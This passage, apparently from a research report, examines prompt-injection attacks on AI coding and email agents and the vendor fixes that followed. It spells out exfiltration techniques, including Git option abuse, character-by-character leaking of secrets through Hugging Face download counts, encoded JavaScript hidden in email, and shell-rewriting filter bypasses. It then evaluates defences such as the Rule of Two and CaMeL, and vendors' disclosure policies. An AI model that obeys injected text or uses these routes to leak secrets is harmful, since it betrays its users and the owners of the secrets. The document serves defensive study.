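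In the first round, Meged used a command that the action ran without asking for permission. The action used Git to save and upload code, so Anthropic had approved some Git commands in advance and screened them with 23 checks. Many of the checks looked for punctuation that can hide a second command inside the first, but Meged's text contained none. Meged instead used an approved Git command with an option that names another program to run. The checks treated the name as harmless text, and Git ran the program, which gave Meged every secret on the runner. Anthropic then removed most shell commands from the action and allowed the rest only by name.

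The second flaw came from a mismatch between two lists. Claude Code ran more than 40 read-only commands without asking, but it confined only those on a shorter list to the project's folder. The others could read any file on the runner. Anthropic at first replied that it had never meant the folder restriction as a security barrier, though it would be interested in seeing a way to use the flaw to steal data. Meged then had Claude read the environment variables with an unconfined command, and an option in the action published the output on the public summary page. Anthropic stopped the output from being published this way but did not restrict which files the commands could read.

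In the third round, Meged could still read secrets but needed a new way to get them out. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages asked for permission before visiting most sites, but Anthropic had approved about 98 in advance, mainly so that agents could look up documentation. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. It displays a download count for each model and counts a request for certain files as a download. Meged published 64 repositories, one for each character a secret might contain. Claude requested a file from the repository for the secret's first character, and Meged checked which count had risen. He repeated this for each remaining character. Each request revealed one character, or 6 bits of information, so a 100-character key would take 100 requests, all to Hugging Face and none to a server that belonged to the attacker.

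Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-54316, in version 2.1.163. The flaw arose because Anthropic had approved the whole hostname, including pages that strangers control, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a copy of the record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute. The official record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), lists "Permissive List of Allowed Inputs" among the types of weakness. GitLab notes in its copy that users with automatic updates had already received the fix when the advisory came out.

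The flaw affects versions starting with 0.2.54, so it already existed while Anthropic was fixing the other two and wasn't created by those patches. The patches had blocked easier attacks, which gave Meged a reason to look for a harder one.

The three attacks had the same injection path and the same target, but each relied on a different mistake in the harness. Anthropic corrected the mistakes one at a time, and the corrections worked. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged stressed that the fixes were not lazy and that "each patch closed the specific hole". But he also learned from each one where Anthropic now drew the line between safe and unsafe, and therefore where to try next. After the third fix, a stranger's issue could still reach Claude on a runner that held secrets. If another approved site publicly counted visits to pages that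 anyone can create, an attacker could use it to get the secrets out in a similar way.

### Paying for each bypass

Anthropic paid Meged in every round. He told Help Net Security that paying was right and that the company had treated him well. But he argued that when the same researcher keeps breaking the same part of the design, each payment signals "we consider this closed" even though the underlying exposure remains. A bounty rewards one bug, so a vendor can pay generously many times and treat each report as isolated.

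The second round partly supports his claim. Anthropic closed the exit that Meged had used but left the file reading alone, and he used it again in the third round. But it is hard to blame the bounty for that, because Anthropic had explained that it did not regard the folder restriction as a security barrier, and it might have made that design judgement without paying anyone.

RyotaK's experience also complicates the criticism. Anthropic paid him $3,800 for his reports and another $1,000 for bypassing the fixes, so the programme did reward a researcher for returning to a patched flaw. Some of the changes that followed, such as stripping secrets from the programs Claude starts, protected against more than the exact steps he had reported. His complaint, nearly the opposite of Meged's, is that researchers have too little incentive to look for such flaws, given the damage these flaws could do.

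Anthropic's documentation for the action warns about prompt injection and concedes that attackers may get past its filtering. An advisory is more likely to mislead users, because it normally ends with the number of the version that contains the fix. The advisory for CVE-2026-54316 correctly lists 2.1.163 as the fixed version, but readers could easily conclude that the agent can now safely handle issues filed by strangers. A vendor could avoid this by keeping a separate case open for the exposure that the bypasses have in common, and it could still pay for every bypass.

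### Google's and OpenAI's repairs

Meged preferred the way Google handled his findings about Gemini CLI, its agent for programmers. Google used the agent to sort issues in Gemini CLI's public repository, where any GitHub user could open an issue, and had it approve every tool call automatically. Google gave the agent a copy of the environment variables with the secrets removed, but the program that started the agent still held the originals, and the agent could read them through the operating system. A list of permitted commands was supposed to prevent this, but Google's software checked the list only when it registered a tool, not when the tool ran. An attacker who opened one issue could obtain the secrets and then change the code.

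On 24 April 2026, Google published an advisory that rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum CVSS score, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). Google tightened the list of permitted commands and changed which folders Gemini CLI trusts. In automated runs, the agent had trusted whatever folder it worked in and loaded the configuration files there. A stranger's pull request could contain configuration files with malicious settings that ran the stranger's code. The owners must now mark a folder as trusted before the agent loads these files. Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, another copy of the advisory, describes this as a breaking change. Mondoo explains that automated tasks that relied on the old behaviour fail to load their settings until somebody updates them.

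Google called this an "Update to the Trust Model", and Meged praised the phrase because it identifies a problem with the design. The name fits because the change drops an assumption about every configuration file at once, and Google accepted that this would break some customers' workflows. However, the change does not stop the model from following instructions in an issue written by a stranger.

Updating Gemini CLI would not fix everything around it. In August, Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* followed an attack on the same repository further, from a public issue into Google's cloud. The runner held a credentials file for a cloud account with permissions so broad that an attacker could gain edit access to the whole cloud project. Google replied that the project was a sandbox used only for sorting issues. But Google's own setup for the GitHub action had created the dangerous permission,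 and its documentation recommended that setup to customers. Anyone who had followed that advice would presumably have to correct the permission in their own cloud account. Pillar's attack also relied on a faulty list of permitted commands, so it does not show that anyone bypassed the April update.

OpenAI's Codex agent worked on issues in two phases that shared a folder. The first phase read text from strangers, and the second held a token for the repository. An injected instruction could make the first phase write a file that the second loaded as its own instructions. OpenAI separated the phases, gave each a fresh copy of the repository and made the agent's sandbox read-only. It also documented the instruction file as an untrusted input, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. These changes fixed OpenAI's own repository, but Meged's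 team warned that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

### Filters for commands and emails

Meged's first bypass worked because Anthropic's checks and Git interpreted the same text differently. Adversa AI, a security company, looked for this kind of mismatch in 11 popular open-source agents and found it in 10, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). Adversa named the flaw GuardFall. The agents' filters compare a command with patterns marked as dangerous and then pass it to Bash, a program that runs shell commands. Bash rewrites the command before running it, for example by removing quotation marks and carrying out any commands nested inside it. A command that passes the filter can therefore become destructive afterwards.

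Adversa identified five classes of bypass. In one, attackers used destructive options in ordinary tools, much as Meged had done with Git. Some agents split a command into its parts before checking it, which caught more of the attacks but not all five classes. If a vendor added each reported command to the list of bad patterns, attackers could keep rephrasing the command.

One agent, Continue, blocked every bypass that Adversa tried by evaluating each command in several stages. GuardFall is therefore a poor example of an unfixable flaw. The filters failed because of how their developers had designed them, not because a language model can't separate instructions from data. Ten other teams, however, had chosen a method that patches could improve only slightly.

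Salt Labs found that a filter in Manus, a general-purpose agent that can read its owner's Gmail, worked too late. The researchers sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus recognised it as malicious and told the owner. But according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the researchers noticed that Manus had begun to carry out the instruction before a safeguard stopped it. They tried several ways of disguising the text and succeeded with an obscure encoding that writes JavaScript code with only a few different characters. Manus apparently meant to decode the text and display it, but it ran the code in the process, and the owner got the warning only afterwards.

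Here the second attack took the same path as the first, an email from a stranger in the same mailbox to the same agent, but was disguised with a new encoding. Salt Labs reported it through Meta's bounty programme and says the attack no longer works. Other encodings may still work if the fix blocks only this one, but they should fail if it prevents Manus from running code while decoding an email.

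### Conventional bugs in the same products

The security company Tenable found a flaw in Anthropic's GitHub Action that an attacker could exploit without manipulating the model. When a user asked Claude to review a pull request, the action fetched the proposed files and loaded any settings among them. Those settings could name a tool server, a program that gives an agent extra tools, and the action started it without requiring approval. An attacker could name their own program in the settings and wait for a trusted user to call Claude. The runner would then execute the program with access to all the workflow's secrets.

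Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* describes a case in which all five assumptions of the old routine held. Tenable reported the flaw on 12 February 2026. The next day, an automated triage system on HackerOne dismissed it as a configuration issue. Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report within the day. They disagreed about the flaw's severity for some weeks. On 24 March Anthropic confirmed that it had released a fix in version 1.0.78, and on 25 March Tenable confirmed that the fix seemed to work.

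Check Point Research had already reported three flaws of this type in Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025, and Anthropic fixed all of them, according to ITPro's *Claude Code flaws left AI tool wide open to hackers*. In one, CVE-2025-59536, a repository's settings could let tool servers run without the user's approval. Tenable's flaw, in a related product, was similar, as was Gemini CLI's automatic trust in folders, which Google removed. The patches appear to have fixed each vulnerability permanently, but the underlying weakness, trusting settings that a stranger can write, kept appearing elsewhere.

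Wiz, another security company, found one more flaw shared by several vendors and called it GhostApproval. A malicious repository could trick six coding assistants into working outside the folder that was supposed to contain them. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw's severity critical or high and fixed it, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*.

### Whether agents differ from other software

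This pattern is arguably normal in software. Programmers often fix the reported case and miss a similar one, and people who hunt for vulnerabilities know to look near a recent patch. Most of the mistakes in these histories were ordinary, such as a badly chosen trusted account, two lists that disagreed, or a permission check in the wrong place. Meged largely agrees. He told Help Net Security that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and that the vulnerabilities lay in how the harness determined what to trust. He proposes an ordinary remedy too, which is for the harness to check again when it uses something instead of relying on a label such as "read-only" that another component attached earlier.

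The reply is right about where the bugs were, and better engineering would therefore have prevented many of these thefts. But the injection path changes what counts as a bug. A command that can read any file is harmless when the programmer asks for it, so Anthropic's first answer to Meged was reasonable by the usual standards. The same command becomes part of a theft once a stranger's text can make Claude run it, and so can a public download counter, which is even more harmless on its own. An agent's vendor therefore has to consider every useful feature, and every combination of features, as a possible step in an attack, which is a much larger job than finding coding errors.

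Anthropic had no fix for prompt injection in Claude equivalent to the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection. As long as the runner held secrets and had ways to send them out, Anthropic had to secure every other part of the harness.

### Which cases get published

These histories don't show how often patches for agents fail, because finders publish attacks that work and journalists prefer to cover a series of bypasses over a fix that held. The successful repair of Tenable's flaw, for example, takes up one line in a timeline. Many of the finders also work for companies that sell security testing or protection for AI systems, so they have a commercial reason to describe a run of bugs as a failure of the whole approach.

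Failed attempts are occasionally reported, but nobody knows how many other researchers tried to break one of these patches, failed, and wrote nothing about it. In late February an autonomous bot probed the GitHub workflows of Microsoft, Datadog and other organisations. It tried to inject instructions into a Claude-based code reviewer through a poisoned configuration file, but Claude noticed and refused, The Next Web reports. Microsoft's researchers first gave a leading AI model access to a runner and let it look for weaknesses for an hour, but it found nothing useful. They found the flaw in the Read tool only after giving the model the action's source code and directing its work.

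## Fixes that change what the agent can do

A vendor can't be sure that a model will ignore injected instructions, but it can limit what happens when the model follows them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends building agents so that untrusted text they read cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper warns that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models, so it proposes agents that can do less. This kind of fix works however the injected instructions are worded, but users lose some of what the agent could do.

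### Three dangerous capabilities

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes a simple way to spot a dangerous agent in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three capabilities:

1. It has access to private data.
2. It reads untrusted content.
3. It can communicate with the outside world.

The email assistant has all three, since its owner's inbox holds password-reset codes, strangers can write to it, and it can open web addresses. If the vendor removes any one of them, the white-lettered email can no longer be used to steal a code. An assistant without private data has no code to find, and one that reads nothing from strangers never receives the request. If the assistant can't communicate outward, the model may find the code and try to send it, but the harness has no tool for sending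 it. None of these fixes relies on the model to resist the attack.

Removing an agent's ability to send data out is hard. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or offers the user a link to click can carry stolen data. He lists such thefts from more than a dozen products since 2023, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the finder had used. Blocking one route leaves the capability in place if there are others, as Meged showed when he got secrets out of Claude Code through a public download counter.

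Users can also combine the three capabilities themselves by connecting tools from different suppliers, such as one that reads web pages, one that opens private files, and one that posts messages. Willison says that vendors can do nothing to protect people who combine tools in this way. This also makes disclosure harder, because every supplier may tell a finder who reports the combination that its own tool works as intended.

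ChatGPT now has an optional setting that restricts the third capability, outward communication. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes this setting, which is intended for people at higher risk, along with warning labels on some features. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks*, Lockdown Mode disables certain tools outright, so no model has to judge whether a particular use is safe. Willison (2026) welcomed this because he considers outward communication by far the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making the product much less useful. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users against a determined data thief.

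### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's list. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve what the agent does.

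Property C covers more than Willison's third capability. Suppose the email assistant reads strangers' messages and can delete emails but can't send anything out. An attacker can't use it to steal data because it lacks that capability, but it still has all three of Meta's properties, and an injected request could make it delete every email in the inbox.

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical assistant, Email-Bot, which receives a spam message with instructions to forward private emails to the attacker. Its developers could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. They could remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. Or they could restrict C by letting it send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first option has a gap, because a friend may forward a stranger's message. The second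 is of little use outside testing. The third preserves most of what an owner wants from an email assistant.

Claude Code's GitHub integration had all three properties, which helps explain why it was so hard to secure. Following RyotaK's advice not to let strangers trigger it removes property A. Some of Anthropic's patches only narrowed property C, by closing individual routes through which data could leave.

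Meta allows an agent to change its configuration during a session. For example, an agent might browse the internet and then permanently switch off outside communication before opening internal systems. But an agent with long-term memory can bring untrusted text into a new session when it reads its notes from earlier ones. Chu describes attacks in which a document corrupts the agent's memory and changes its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. A developer who follows the rule would therefore have to treat notes from sessions involving untrusted text as untrusted input.

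### How CaMeL plans before it reads

The Rule of Two removes a property from the whole agent. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, tries to keep all three properties and control how data moves between them. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the owner's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

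Willison (2025) describes what DeepMind added in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a security policy.

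Suppose the owner asks the email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The privileged model receives only that request and writes a three-step program that fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarise them, and displays the result. The quarantined model reads the white-lettered email and may well obey it, but it can only return text. No step in the program opens a web address, so the theft fails before any policy has to stop it.

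The policy matters when the owner's own request involves sending something. Suppose she writes, "Find Bob's address in my last email and send him the draft contract." Suppose also that an attacker wrote that email and hid a line in it that gives an address the attacker controls as Bob's.

1. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
2. The quarantined model looks for Bob's address, believes the hidden line and returns the attacker's address. The interpreter labels this address untrusted as well, because it came from the email.
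3. The interpreter fetches the contract.
4. The program calls the tool that sends email, with the attacker's address as the recipient. The policy for this tool allows only trusted recipients. The address isn't among the owner's known contacts, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the owner to approve it.

Willison's original design had no labels, so it would have sent the contract. The DeepMind paper used a similar example to point out this flaw. But the policy cannot distinguish Bob's real address from a false one, so the interpreter would also have stopped the message if the email had been genuine and Bob a new contact.

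### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

The DeepMind team claimed that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in a simulated office, chat service, bank and travel agency, with injections planted in what the agent reads. Other researchers have since measured the drawbacks of that protection.

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 96 of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. An undefended agent completed 83 of them (86.5%) when nobody was attacking it. CaMeL in its strict mode completed 35 (36.5%), less than half as many.

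*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each three times. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL succeeded in 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. With a second model, successful runs fell from 34 to 18. CaMeL stopped the attack in every run that finished with the policies on. The test was small and the margins of error overlap, but Choi and colleagues' larger test also found a drop.

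The tasks fail for two reasons. The first is that the privileged model commits to a plan before it has seen any data, so it can't add a step if a search result shows that one is needed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which one of CaMeL's designers co-wrote, measured this effect separately by running CaMeL without policies. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, this setup lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

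The other reason is that policies forbid some actions the user wants. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a bill from a file and pay it, but a strict policy forbids payments determined by text from a file. Better models should reduce the first problem, because they can anticipate more of what might happen, but not the second, because the interpreter will block a forbidden payment however good the plan is.

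Garby and colleagues reduced this second drawback with their own agent, Randori. Before Randori's model reads anything an attacker could have written, it may declare that a particular piece of untrusted data is acceptable for a particular step. With GPT-5.2 and the checks always on, Randori succeeded in 36 of 48 runs. Across three models, attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

Both successes came from a single case, in which the user told the agent to pay the bill in a file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't help here, because the real bill and the false one come from the same file. According to Garby and colleagues, the CaMeL team had already encountered this case and excluded it from the attacks their design is meant to stop.

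Whether CaMeL is worth these losses depends on attacks outside the standard test sets, because the newest models resist nearly all the attacks in those sets without it. Choi and colleagues' undefended agent fell for only 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections, and in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a score of zero on a benchmark may reflect the attacks in it, not immunity to stronger ones.

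### Forged data and faulty labels

Choi and colleagues tested one such attack. They wrote text that made a model misread the structure of its input, so that one email from a stranger looked like two, the second apparently from someone the owner trusts. The agent received no new instructions and continued the owner's task, but it relied on forged facts. Detectors trained to find suspicious instructions were ineffective, and one flagged none of the 108 attacks.

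| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Success rate of forged data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 49.1% |
| Random tags on field names | 83.3% | 28.7% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy | 81.4% | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 36.5% | 0% |

Only CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack. In its normal mode, 23.1% of attacks succeeded, which Choi and colleagues traced to a bug. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's response, the software dropped the label marking that value as untrusted, so the policy allowed it. They reported the bug, which a patch can fix, to CaMeL's developers.

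Garby and colleagues found subtler faults in the labelling. Suppose a program starts with a flag meaning "this customer is rich" and clears it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the clearing step never runs, so CaMeL doesn't label the flag as depending on the balance. But the flag still reveals that the balance is high, and a later step could send the flag to anyone. The leak requires the privileged model to write such a program, which may be hard to arrange for an attacker who can't address the model directly. Randori's interpreter has a machine-checked proof that rules out leaks of this type.

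CaMeL's guarantee also covers only a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that read a database, and one that sent messages. They asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of some job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the details to the outside address.

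The fix gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data. In an extended version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL and zero with the separate channels. The further drop in completed tasks was small on AssetOpsBench, averaging 3.2 percentage points.

### False answers and automatic approval

Even with a faultless version of CaMeL, the quarantined model could still produce false text. The email with white lettering can't make the agent open a web address, but it can make the summary say that a meeting is cancelled or leave out an urgent deadline. The summary could also give false new bank details for a supplier, and the owner might then pay the attacker herself. Meta likewise lists misinformation in the agent's response among the outcomes that the Rule of Two does not prevent.

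Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Progent let through more than a fifth of the forged-data attacks because its policies did not restrict the values that the attackers had corrupted. A policy can instead block so much that users switch it off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools, as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

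Meta's rule and CaMeL both fall back on asking the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic says, so the figure doesn't prove that people approve carelessly, but it does mean that a dangerous request arrives after many safe ones. In response, Anthropic now lets Claude work without most of these prompts by default, and says this mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested.

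Even an attentive user may approve a harmful action if the agent's explanation is wrong. When Choi and colleagues attacked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI with forged data, each agent asked for confirmation before running the attacker's command. But the agents' explanations repeated forged claims, such as that a project's maintainer had recommended the command, and the researchers expect users to approve. Approval works better when the harness shows a fact that the model can't alter, such as the recipient's full address.

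### What a vendor can claim after each kind of fix

A filter, a retrained model and a changed permission can all stop the same reported exploit, but they support different statements in an advisory.

| Fix | What the vendor can claim | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | It blocked a measured share of a stated set of attacks | New wording gets through |
| Retrained model | This version obeyed injections at a measured rate in a stated setting | New wording gets through, and other settings may be worse |
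| Removed permission | The agent cannot take this action, whatever it reads | The agent misuses its other permissions or gives false answers |
| CaMeL-style design | Untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan or reach protected tools against the policy | The labels or the policy contain mistakes, or an allowed action does harm |

Claims about filters go out of date fastest. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, tested the detector PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks to zero, and a vendor could truthfully have published that figure, but the generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. That loss is similar to some of the losses under CaMeL, but PIGuard provides no guarantee.

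Removing a permission fits the traditional software disclosure routine because the vendor can name the version that lacks it, and anyone can confirm that it is missing. The vendor must still word the claim narrowly. Users can rely on "the assistant can no longer open web addresses" but not on "the assistant is protected against prompt injection", even if both describe the same patch.

### How to test a fix before closure

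To close a report, a vendor needs evidence suited to the kind of fix. The following sequence is a proposal, not an established standard, and draws on how earlier fixes failed.

The vendor first repeats the finder's steps, many times if the exploit worked only sometimes. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the vendor can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. The vendor therefore needs about 300 failures in a row to claim that the exploit now works less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 to claim less than 0.1%.

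Testers reword the injected text, disguise it and change the user's request. On *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, generated attacks against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action most open, and 13.9% when the user had specified everything. A vendor that tests only precise requests will therefore underestimate how often attacks succeed.

**Testers should also try other inputs and channels.** If the report concerned a shared document and a web address, they should try emails and calendar invitations as inputs, and the other ways of sending data out. For the agent with four inputs and three channels, that means testing all 12 routes. Speaking to Help Net Security, Meged advised tracing every place where a later stage with different privileges uses the agent's output, because a harmless result may become dangerous when another program publishes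 it or loads it as configuration. For agents with a memory, testers should plant the text in one session and look for its effects in another. Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks lasting across sessions, so vendors will have to devise these tests themselves.

**An adaptive attacker should test the defence within a stated budget.** The budget should cover the number of attempts, the time and people available, and what the attackers know about the defence. Failure to break a defence means little if the testers had an hour and no source code. Microsoft's AI model found nothing in Claude Code's GitHub Action under those conditions.

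**Developers should publish the attack success rate that remains after a fix.** They should report it with the attack budget, the tasks tested, the number of ordinary tasks the fix broke, and a realistic margin of error. In one test by Garby and colleagues, an agent resisted all 141 runs of the harder attacks. Because these were three runs each of 47 combinations of task and attack, the researchers calculate that the true resistance rate could be as low as 92.4%.

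Testers can check that a permission has been removed by sending the forbidden tool call straight to the harness, without the model. If the harness rejects every form of the call they can construct, they don't need to know which wording would have led the model to make it. This is ordinary software testing, and it can find mistakes such as CaMeL's lost labels. Testers would need the adaptive attacker only for actions the agent can still take.

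Suppose the vendor of the email assistant removes the assistant's ability to open web addresses and then runs all these tests. The vendor might report that the assistant can no longer open any address, and that adaptive attackers made it hide or delete a message in 12 of 3,000 attempts (0.4%). The vendor could then close the finder's report, because the reported theft is no longer possible, and open a separate case for the hidden and deleted messages.

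Vendors and finders already do some of this. Finders commonly replay their own exploits after a patch, as Tenable did. OpenAI trains an automated attacker against its browser agent, and companies publish attack success rates for new models, but those rates measure a whole model in a test environment, not the patch for a particular report. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in CyberSensus' *OpenAI Closes the Exits*, says Lockdown Mode substantially reduces the risk of data theft but does not guarantee against it, and gives no number for the reduction or the remaining risk. Anthropic came closer to the proposal with its 99% figure for the classifier that blocks a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, but that figure covers only the replay and perhaps some variants, not an adaptive attacker.

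## Which AI flaws vendors accept as vulnerabilities

The vendor first decides whether a report is in scope. A disclosure policy normally lists the products outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw the vendor wants to hear about. If a report falls outside these, the vendor may close it without judging whether the flaw is real. The finder then gets no reward, and the vendor makes no promise to fix anything or publish an advisory. The finder may also lose some legal protection, since a vendor's promise not to sue generally covers only research that follows its rules.

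A finder whose report is rejected can object, as Tenable did successfully when HackerOne dismissed its report on Claude Code's GitHub Action. They can also take the flaw to a coordinator, publish it, or keep working on it until they can demonstrate an effect the vendor can't dismiss.

Some finders think AI vendors reject far too many reports. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), a column from a security company, says the company's researchers found ways to steal data, exploit AI browsers and corrupt assistants' memories, and that vendors "almost universally" replied that this was not their problem. By its account, the vendors took responsibility for the model but treated prompt injection, browser security and user error as outside their programmes. This is one company's experience, and the vendors' written policies suggest something closer to the reverse,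 since they accept flaws in the system around a model more readily than flaws in the model itself.

### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues compiled a list of 264 companies, after merging duplicates, from product lists in nine AI-related categories kept by Gartner, a market research company. Some make models, and others make applications or development tools. The researchers looked for each company's disclosure policy in the standard security file on its website, on three bounty platforms and through search engines.

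Of the 264 vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran a disclosure programme without rewards, and 8% gave only a contact address. The other 96 (36%) had no public channel. Model providers did best, with 8% lacking a channel, while 68% of data science platforms lacked one. Gartner's lists favour established products, and Piao and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to smaller vendors.

Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each one, for example as accepting a type of flaw or explaining why the vendor excludes it. Two of them separately labelled the same 100 passages to check the labels' reliability. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

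The study sorts all 264 vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors, 17%).** These explain which AI reports they want and where to send them. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were among the nine with the most detailed rules. Eight others, including OpenAI, kept AI flaws out of their reward programmes but offered a separate channel for them.
- **Silent (115 vendors, 44%).** These have a policy or a contact address but do not address AI flaws.
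- **Restrictive (103 vendors, 39%).** This group consists of the 96 vendors without a channel and seven that explicitly refuse AI reports.

The last label is a little misleading, because very few of those vendors had refused anything. It is also hard to tell what a vendor accepts when its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor's policy didn't, yet the company had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code through its agent. The profiles also don't quite match the count of 48, since the proactive vendors and the seven vendors that refused add up to 53.

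### Acceptance by type of flaw

For each type of flaw, the study counted how often the policies declared it in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In-scope mentions | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 | 45% |
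| Jailbreaking | 3 of 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements that a model makes up) | 1 of 7 | 14% |

The paper's summary gives 17% for hallucination, which doesn't match the paper's own counts. All these percentages are shares of mentions in the 48 policies that discuss AI, so the 71% for prompt injection doesn't mean that 71% of AI vendors accept it. At most ten of the 264 vendors, under 4%, explicitly said they accept it, though others may do so under their general terms. The counts are also so small that one vendor changing its policy could double the rate for hallucination.

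Policies most often accepted flaws that they described by their effect on a system, such as access to another customer's data (29 of 32 mentions, or 91%). They less often accepted flaws that they described by technique, such as jailbreaking, or by a kind of bad content. A finder who has used a jailbreak to reach somebody else's records would therefore do well to mention the access to those records in the report's title.

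Eight vendors excluded flaws with no demonstrated security impact, and seven excluded cases where the model was behaving as expected. Five cited reproducibility as a reason for exclusion, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Meta's policy excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", and OpenAI's excluded those that "cannot be fixed directly". The ordinary disclosure process assumes that a failure can be reproduced and its cause removed, and these vendors excluded flaws that did not meet those assumptions.

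Of 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other bugs, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional flaw.

The mismatch between reported incidents and what vendors accept is largest for content problems. Discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents in the study, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about them. The incident database relies heavily on news stories, which probably inflates the 41% figure. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track such problems through a separate reporting system, though they do not argue that the problems belong in a bug bounty.

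### OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

These four companies' rules differed considerably in August 2025, when the study's record ends. OpenAI excluded model flaws from its bounty, arguing that they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Misinformation was "strictly out of scope" because solving it usually takes substantial research. Finders could report AI problems through the separate channel, without a reward.

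Google ran an Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program for risks it described as "often inherent to product features". The program accepted reports of model extraction because a model's design and weights are valuable intellectual property. It excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and complete mitigation might be infeasible.

Microsoft published a separate severity table for AI flaws and defined some of them precisely. An input counted as an adversarial perturbation, for example, only if it produced "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output". An input that worked six times in ten would not qualify. Microsoft also revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study, mainly to change how it evaluated and paid for reports.

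Anthropic invited reports of safety concerns about Claude and had extended its bounty to the safeguards around its models. In 2026 Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme, for jailbreaks that defeat the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Those safeguards include classifiers, which are separate models that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

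1. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
2. High-risk uses that defenders also need, such as developing exploits. Anthropic intends to block these until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
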